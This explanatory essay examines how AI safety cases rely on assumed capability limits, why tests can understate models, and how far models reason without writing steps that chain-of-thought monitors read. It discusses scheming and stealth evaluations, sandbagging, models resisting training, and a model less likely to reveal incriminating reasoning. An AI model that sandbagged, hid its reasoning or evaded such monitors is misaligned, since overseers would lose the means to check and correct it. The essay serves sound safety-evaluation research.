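# Checking that a deployed AI model cannot do more than its safety case assumes

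## What an assumed limit does in a safety argument

Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually tests whether the model can do certain dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model fails, the company treats that as a reason to think release is safe. This reasoning is part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. An inability argument is the part of a safety case meant to show that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. It depends on at least one assumed limit, which is a statement that the model cannot do something, or cannot do it reliably.

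Suppose a developer gives a model a set of hacking tasks, the model fails them, and the developer concludes that it could not cause a serious cyberattack. The testing lab Irregular reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that models once routinely failed at basics such as finding an exploitable flaw in a web application, but that a newer generation did substantially better on a range of specific tasks.

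### The inability argument and its templates

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave an early general statement of the argument. It compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe wherever it lies because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. In a control argument, which relies on restrictions around the system, the robber is an adult in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free but firmly law-abiding. In a deference argument, the owner takes the word of a credible security manager that the diamond is safe. The paper sets a high bar for inability, requiring that the system be unable to cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

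The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, says that an inability argument is implicit in any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument explicit for hacking. It starts from the claim that the model adds no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim into risk models, each made of an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

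Each risk model then becomes a set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can mark these by checking whether the solver found the string. The developer also needs to know how people of different skill levels score on the same exercises. The final claim is narrow enough to check, since it is only that the model does not raise a non-expert's score to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.

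Every step in this argument needs a side-claim, such as that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite its evidence. One is that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues assume a few side-claims without supporting them, including that they have named all the main ways a test can understate a model's ability.

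### Four links between a failed test and a safe model

The hacking developer's conclusion passes through four assumptions, which correspond closely to the premises that Clymer and colleagues set out.

Proxy validity is the assumption that the test tasks stand in for the harm. Testers cannot have a model attack a real power grid, so they use a proxy task that is safer or cheaper. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If an attacker can achieve the same result without the skill the proxy measures, a model's failure at the proxy is weak evidence that it cannot do the dangerous task.

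Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, because that would take both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests had found the model short of at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found weaknesses in this argument. The reviewers looked for severe harms that had needed no stealth and found the case of the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software update in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. They also judged that the model's failure on the stealth tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that it did not robustly show such stealth on those tasks, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacked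 the skill in deployment. Whether the test results carry over to deployment is a question of proxy validity, which a developer cannot settle by running the same tasks again.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing budget or training. The hacking developer assumes that this effort was enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case where that assumption failed. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of memory flaws. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. With the new harness, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. A developer who treated 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated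 the model, because the original harness held its score down.

Clymer and colleagues would have developers go further and fine-tune the model, which means training it more on a smaller set of examples. If it still fails after training on human demonstrations of the task, they count that as strong evidence of inability. They warn that this result can mislead if the examples are too few, the training doesn't work properly, or the model can do the task by a method the demonstrations don't contain. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. How much effort is enough depends on which attackers the developer is concerned about. Goemans and colleagues accept a limited effort to draw out the model's abilities where the attacker is an amateur, but point out that a state may have private collections of software flaws that no tester can match.

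Coverage is the assumption that the tasks include the routes an attacker would take. It depends on the red team, the people who play the attacker and list those routes. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will always miss some routes, so they require only that it be about as good at finding them as the people or AI systems it is meant to anticipate. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might meet that standard for human misuse, though states would be hard to match. They see no clear way to meet it for AI systems acting on their own, which may find routes that humans do not notice. The cyber template splits attacks into conventional and novel. The developer tests for the conventional ones and promises to watch for the novel ones after release, since nobody can list attacks that do not exist yet. For novel attacks, the argument therefore relies on the developer to notice them in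 time and be willing to withdraw a product that earns money, rather than on a measured inability of the model. Goemans and colleagues list doubts about both the noticing and the willingness.

Currency is the assumption that a test result still holds in deployment, and developers have rules on retesting to protect it. A result can go out of date when users build better harnesses or developers update their models. Barrett and colleagues add that some of the abilities on DeepMind's list, including situational awareness, make a model more useful, so the company is working to add abilities that its own safety case says the model lacks. They want the safety case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

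Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that development stop where the justification is inadequate. They also think many of these assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so the rule would be severe. Goemans and colleagues expect less. They accept that some claims in their template may turn out false, but think writing the argument down still helps because people can then disagree about a particular step.

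### Why success and failure count differently

If the model solves one of the hacking tasks, the developer knows that it can solve that task. If it fails, the developer knows only that it did not solve it this time, with these tools. Barnett and Thiergart express this as a matter of bounds: a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, and a failure sets no upper bound. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws the underlying distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it. Performance requires competence, but competence can be there without the performance. (A success has its own limit, since a model that solves an exercise may still fail against a defended network.)

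When a model fails a test, that is evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. Barrett and colleagues weigh a test result by asking whether it would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. A model without the ability is certain to fail, while a model with it fails with probability *m*, the chance that the test misses the ability. A failure therefore multiplies the odds in favour of inability by 1/*m*. The odds rise tenfold if the test would miss a real ability one time in ten, but only by a quarter if it would miss it eight times in ten. Nobody knows *m*, however, and Barrett and colleagues declined to publish numbers of this kind because the inputs were too subjective. Adding more tasks helps less than it seems to, since one weakness in the harness can make the model fail all of them.

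A capable model might also fail because of its propensities. A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the two differently. For a capability, it uses a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of success is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the difference, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, it multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is neither too weak nor too strong. Its example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A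 reckless model chooses the 1% chance and a timid one chooses the $10, even if both calculate the averages correctly.

On the hacking tasks, a model that refuses to attack computers scores zero, and so does a model that does not know how. Only the second model's score supports an inability argument, because a user who talks the first model out of refusing removes the protection. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart want testers to have versions of the model without safety training. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is harder to tell apart from inability than refusal is, because the model appears to be trying.

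Developers can learn from how a model fails as well as how often. A failure mode is a characteristic way a model goes wrong, such as losing track of a long task. If the hacking model understands each step of an attack but forgets what it has already tried, the developer's assumed limit is a limit on its memory. A better harness might remove that limit, and ordinary customers want that fix too.

### Three ways for a limit to go out of date

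A new model may replace the tested one, and then even a sound test result describes a model that people have stopped using. In hacking, this now happens quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

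The same model may get better tools, a larger budget or more training. The institute's cyber tests cap the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the researchers think removing the cap would raise success rates so much that they could no longer calculate their usual measure reliably. A safety case that cites a capped result therefore needs a reason why attackers would stay within the cap.

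The first test may also have been wrong because the testers made a mistake in running it, set the pass mark in the wrong place or chose tasks that did not track the harm. In that case the limit never existed, and the developer has been running the model on a false belief since release. The developer then needs to run a new test, as it would for a new model, and also review what users have been able to do in the meantime.

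Real cases can be hard to classify. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% could reflect a better tool, Project Naptime, or a weak original test. The model and the flaws were the same, and Project Naptime appeared only about two months after the benchmark. A safety case that relied on the 5% would have been out of date almost as soon as its author finished it, so the original test was arguably too weak to support an assumed limit at all.

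### The forecast that inability arguments would fail

Developers and regulators use these tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. An inability argument has room for error when a model scores far below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. The AI Security Institute says confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. Errors in the proxy or the elicitation that made no difference at lower scores can then change whether the model is judged to be below the threshold.

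Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop holding as AI systems became more capable. They rated the argument strong for weak systems but gave it their lowest mark for scalability, because an AI able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. They predicted that developers would move from arguments based on inability to ones based on control, and then to ones based on trustworthiness. Early in 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research as predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

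That was about right for biology. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records that several companies released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Hacking capabilities took somewhat longer to reach the highest thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model and slowed work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold. By September the company was planning a broad release in which only a limited group of testers could use the model's full power (Fried,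 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

In both fields, the safety argument failed once developers could no longer say that a model couldn't do the worst thing, even though no one had shown that it could. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

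A developer that relies on safeguards still has to assume some limits on what its model can do. The AI Security Institute expects safety arguments for more capable systems to keep relying on some claims about inability, and Clymer and colleagues likewise build control arguments on the claim that neither users nor the AI can evade the controls. If the developer in the hacking example now admits that its model can attack a network, and relies on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, it has to assume that the model cannot plan the attack without writing the plan down.

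## Published claims about what models cannot do, and how they fared

Researchers have published many claims about what AI models cannot do, and some are now old enough to check against later models. A claimed limit may be a testing artefact, meaning that the failure came mostly from the test rather than from the model's lack of ability. It may have been true of the tested models but outgrown by later ones, or it may still hold.

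A safety case that relied on a testing artefact was never sound, while one that relied on a limit later models overcame was right for a while, and its developer needs to know for how long. Some published claims combine several findings, some of which may hold up better than others.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned in *The Illusion of Thinking* whether "reasoning models" reason in any general way. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers tested them on four puzzles instead of the usual mathematics tests, partly because models may have seen the answers to those tests in training. Puzzles also let the researchers raise the difficulty one step at a time while keeping the rules the same.

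The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one. Most of the models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

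The models' accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started writing less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. They did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

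Critics replied within days that the test was at fault. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves, 12 take 4,095 and 15 take 32,767. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that writing each move takes about 10 tokens. The answer for 15 disks would then take roughly 328,000 tokens, five times the token limit. The largest puzzle that fits is 12 disks, at about 41,000 tokens. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. The River Crossing test had a worse problem, because the models were scored zero on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

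Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, removing towers of more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and most of their result held. An eight-disk answer needs only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the token budget, and Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapses well before the limit. He argues that models choose to cut long answers short, and in one replication a model did say it would stop to save space. But a model that stops early should leave a correct, unfinished list. Shojaee and colleagues found that the lists typically went wrong at around move 40 of the 255 for eight disks, which looks much more like a mistake than a choice. On River Crossing, the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

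An independent replication published in between, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that answer length could not be the obstacle. The model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. But it easily solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Among the solvable River Crossing puzzles, it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

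Compounding errors may explain part of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *T* moves without a mistake with probability *p*^*T*. With one error per thousand moves, it would finish 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. Accuracy would collapse even though the model was no worse at any single move. Compounding cannot explain all of the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. One possible remedy is to catch errors as they happen. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of many model calls that did this and completed a task of more than a million steps without a mistake.

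The Apple paper's reported failures on the tallest towers and the unsolvable crossings were artefacts, but the failure at eight disks was real for the models of the time. People could get round it by asking for a program or, a few months later, by splitting the work across many calls. It is less clear how far a single model can now get by writing out every move in one go. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that larger models, and models given more room to reason, could carry out longer tasks. But researchers were still using the Tower of Hanoi to study breakdowns in long tasks when *LEAD* appeared in March 2026. A developer who wanted to treat the eight-disk failure as an assumed limit would have had to show that the model had no other way to reach the answer, but it could reach it with a short program, as Lawsen showed.

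### Two benchmarks that started near zero

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. Its makers, the ARC Prize Foundation, designed it to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3%, a figure that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. (Both did better still with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models.)

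This limit was real in March but had largely disappeared by the autumn. Before the launch, ARC Prize had also predicted that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. That prediction failed too: with the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

Scores on the previous version of the test also rose, but more slowly. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) advised readers to treat any score under 5% as noise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the winner of the annual contest had reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

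A score near zero is easy to misread as a wide margin of safety. A model that has almost worked out the rules of a game can score zero, as can one that doesn't understand them at all, so a developer can't tell from the score how close the model is to succeeding. The easier test versions that Clymer and colleagues recommend help because scores on them start to rise first.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 also does not settle much about other tasks. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI reasoning, called Astra impressive but said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

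In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

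Whether this limit has fallen depends on how it is worded. The claim that AI agents can do almost no freelance projects to a professional standard was true in 2025 and is now false, but the weaker claim that they fail at most freelance projects is, on these figures, still true. It also depends on the model. Anthropic's results put both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, half the score of Fable 5.2. A safety case that assumed that current AI could score no higher than 25% would have been right about the first two models but wrong about Fable 5.2.

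### Novices doing biology with AI help

In early 2025, AI models began to beat specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sceptics could reply that answering questions is very different from doing laboratory work. Two studies from February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices, and their results seem to conflict.

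Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus. Everyone had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference.

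Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices only on computer-based tasks. Ten novices without a science background and 47 with one worked through eight sets of difficult biology problems, some for as long as 13 hours. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's because only the 47 novices with a science background were randomly assigned, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

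The most obvious reason the results differ is that the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues required only correct written answers, while Hong and colleagues required people to do delicate work by hand, several times, without spoiling it. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube above any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a technique teaches more than reading about it. Novices may also have been unable to tell when a model was wrong, and Hong and colleagues found that models often gave incorrect details on one of the harder tasks. Even on computer-based tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models.

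The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were hints of an effect. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with anything from no benefit to one large enough to worry a biosecurity official.

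The claim that AI does not much help novices with wet-lab work still stands, but the evidence for it is weak. It rests on one underpowered trial, by Hong and colleagues, of models from mid-2025, and it seems to stand mainly because nobody has published a repeat with newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models could do. The trial has nonetheless influenced forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that their estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

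### Old models in new papers

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025. Its results came out in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4, one of the main models tested, was nine months old. The newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, was six months old, and participants could use it only in the trial's last week. The computer study relied partly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a year old when the study was published. At the end of 2026, both studies provide evidence about models from around 18 months earlier.

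*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 papers on language models in medicine. For each paper that named a model, it measured the time between the release of the newest model named and the paper's publication. The average delay grew from about four months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months by the middle of 2026. The typical randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old.

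Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials looked out of date because 62% of them had tested a discontinued model family, against 16% of preprints. The time that good trials take was mostly not the reason, since among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than other papers (though only 22 trials fell into this group). Researchers could fix much of this by naming the newest model when they register a trial and allowing for a replacement later. Half of the trials did not specify which version they had used, so nobody can say exactly which system their findings describe.

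An outdated finding does little harm if readers can see when the test was done. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of 18,574 papers across several fields, estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general when the researchers had tested particular models. Readers can then mistake a result about one old model for a limit on all models. Only 18% of the papers available to the audit in full text gave the date of the test. Those that did covered models much closer to the best available, so the typical gap may be smaller than the audit's headline figure. Gringras and Salahshoor also caution that a finding isn't wrong just because it came from an older model, since a newer one might fail the same test.

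### Limits that have held, and the ones people remember

Some newer models do fail the same tests. In August 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published by the security publication Lawfare, listed things that language models could not do as reasons to doubt that human-level AI would arrive by 2027. One was the original ARC test, where the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. That example is now outdated, given what models score on the harder versions. Another was that models make things up, and they still do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review from September 2026, describes human reviewers finding fabricated or unsupported claims in papers that AI systems had written on their own and an automated reviewer had approved. Most of the results in that review come from models older than the current best, so the newest may fabricate less often.

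The claim that survived probably did so because it is about reliability. A single success refutes "models cannot solve this puzzle", but refuting "models cannot be trusted not to invent a source" requires showing that failures have become rare, which takes many trials and agreement on how rare they must be.

Scientific judgment may be another limit of this kind. *NIBench* (2026) gave two older and two newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same three questions about brain-imaging data and checked their conclusions against reference answers. The newer models did better than the older ones on some points and worse on others. This is weak evidence at best, because there were only three questions and three attempts at each.

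Famous cases are a poor guide to how often claimed limits are surpassed, because a model that passes a test it used to fail makes news, while one that fails it again usually does not. Suppose that 20 of 100 published limits are surpassed within a year, and that researchers write up 15 of those but only 8 of the 80 that held. About 65% of the limits in the follow-ups would have been surpassed, when the true share was 20%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* shows a similar gap in reporting. It reports large gains on the tests that researchers had repeated on later models, but no later results for others. Those limits may have held, or perhaps nobody checked.

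The choice of tests adds to the effect. ARC-AGI-3 used tasks that models failed, so scores could hardly fall, and companies then competed to raise them. A weakness that no leaderboard measures may last longer because nobody is working on it.

Readers who follow the news can overestimate how often models overcome published limits. Journals can cause the opposite error when papers rely on old evidence. If a 2026 paper reports that "AI" fails at something but tested a model from 2024, the limit looks as if it had been confirmed on current models.

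A fairer count would start from a list that someone wrote before the results were known, as Kannegieter did, and repeat every test on it with current models. For safety cases, the list would need some less famous tests, such as whether a model can combine two remembered facts without writing out the step between them.

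## How much a model can reason without writing its steps down

A developer can read a model's chain of thought, but cannot as easily read the computation that happens before the model writes anything. If hard problems force a model to write out its steps, a harmful plan should show up in the text, where a monitor can catch it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The researchers, who came from several rival companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to evaluate how well people could monitor their models and to report the results, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

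The opportunity lasts only as long as models can do little reasoning without writing it down. Other safety claims depend on the same limit, including Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities, by which it means the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight used to evaluate and restrain them.

Even a firm limit on how much a model can reason without writing its steps down would not guarantee that monitoring works. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families in which monitoring failed even though the models needed their written reasoning to reach the answer. But if a model can do the reasoning internally, a monitor may have nothing to read, so researchers have tried to measure how much reasoning a model can do internally.

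### Two facts and the step between them

The simplest test is a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", a model has to recall that John Lennon sang it and then that Lennon married Yoko Ono. It can write "John Lennon" in a chain of thought and use that to look up the second fact, but without a chain of thought it has to work out the middle step internally. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) reasoned that if models struggled to answer even these questions without a chain of thought, they might also have to write down the much longer reasoning needed to cause serious harm.

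Questions about famous people are a poor test, because names like Lennon and Ono appear together in many documents and a model may remember the answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts about fictional characters, such as who a character's spouse was and where that spouse was born. For 450 pairs, the training also included two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243, the researchers trained the models only on the separate facts and then asked the two-hop questions.

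The models recalled the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues found that neither making Llama 3 8B store the first fact in earlier layers than the second nor training it to represent the middle step internally worked.

A developer who stopped there would have wrongly concluded, on good evidence, that the model had this limit. Llama 3 8B did better when Balesni and colleagues paired an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out any steps, although it knew the real fact only about 65% of the time. It also had some success when both invented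 facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues concluded that models can do two-hop reasoning internally, and warned that artificial experiments can lead researchers to underestimate a model's ability, just as memorised answers can lead them to overestimate it.

Later models were much better at combining two real facts. One set of questions used combinations that a model was unlikely to have memorised, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones, while the much older GPT-4 managed about 10% and 4%. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Elicitation made a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro got its best scores when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which may let a model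 do more computation before it answers. Without the count, it scored 46% and 18%. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, the largest with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The two-hop question was about as easy as such a question can be. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that three other people were born in the same years as the first three. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The best of the eight-billion-parameter models reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt.

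Allen-Zhu's result is compatible with Gemini 3 Pro's because Allen-Zhu tested small models straight after pretraining, their first round of training, and says that larger models may well learn the skill. Size is probably not the only obstacle, because Llama 3 8B is just as small and had some success when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in its prompt. Allen-Zhu's results were also public by December 2025, so this is another new paper with older evidence. A developer could cite it as evidence of a limit on small, partly trained models, but not on the models that companies now release.

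### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

Hops are hard to relate to real dangers, since nobody knows how many hops planning a cyberattack takes. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff used human working time instead. Their measure, the no-chain-of-thought time horizon, is the time people typically need for tasks that a model gets right in 50% of attempts without writing any reasoning.

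Ward and colleagues began with Think Fast, a suite of 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and some safety-related questions. They ran 14 models on it, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). To keep the models from writing out their reasoning first, they told them to answer immediately and restricted the output format so that nothing could come before the answer.

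Each question also needed a human time, meaning how long a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper but no AI. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials to get times for others. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and asked it for estimates.

Ward and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the human time for a question, the chance that the model answers correctly is σ(α − β ln *t*), where σ is the same S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities. α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its success falls as questions get longer. The chance is 50% when α − β ln *t* = 0, so the time horizon is e^(α/β). To see how much the answer depended on their sample, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing benchmarks, questions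 and model runs at random from the originals.

GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

Ward and colleagues got a similar result when they measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. The horizon doubled every 437 days on this measure, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens. The trend also held when they left out any single model or kept only the questions with measured human times.

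This was fairly good news for overseers. METR had found that the length of software tasks models could complete with written reasoning doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues explain the difference by saying that most of the gains since GPT-4 came from reasoning in writing, which people can read.

Ward and colleagues thought three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They thought three minutes was probably too little for complex, long-term planning, but that 25 minutes would let a model subvert oversight much more. They called their figure a lower bound, because models trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, and better elicitation might raise the figure.

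The three-minute figure was also very imprecise. Its 95% interval ran from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so the data were compatible with a model that could already do reasoning that takes a human an hour, without writing down its steps.

### GPT-6 Astra outgrows the test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company acknowledged in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

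Researchers then ran 37 of the Think Fast benchmarks on Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 had done so on four. On the 31 benchmarks that call for a very short answer, the fitted curve put Astra's horizon for 50% success at two and a half hours. That number means little because the suite had too few long questions to show where Astra begins to fail, which left the curve nearly flat. The same curve put the horizon for 80% success at only one minute.

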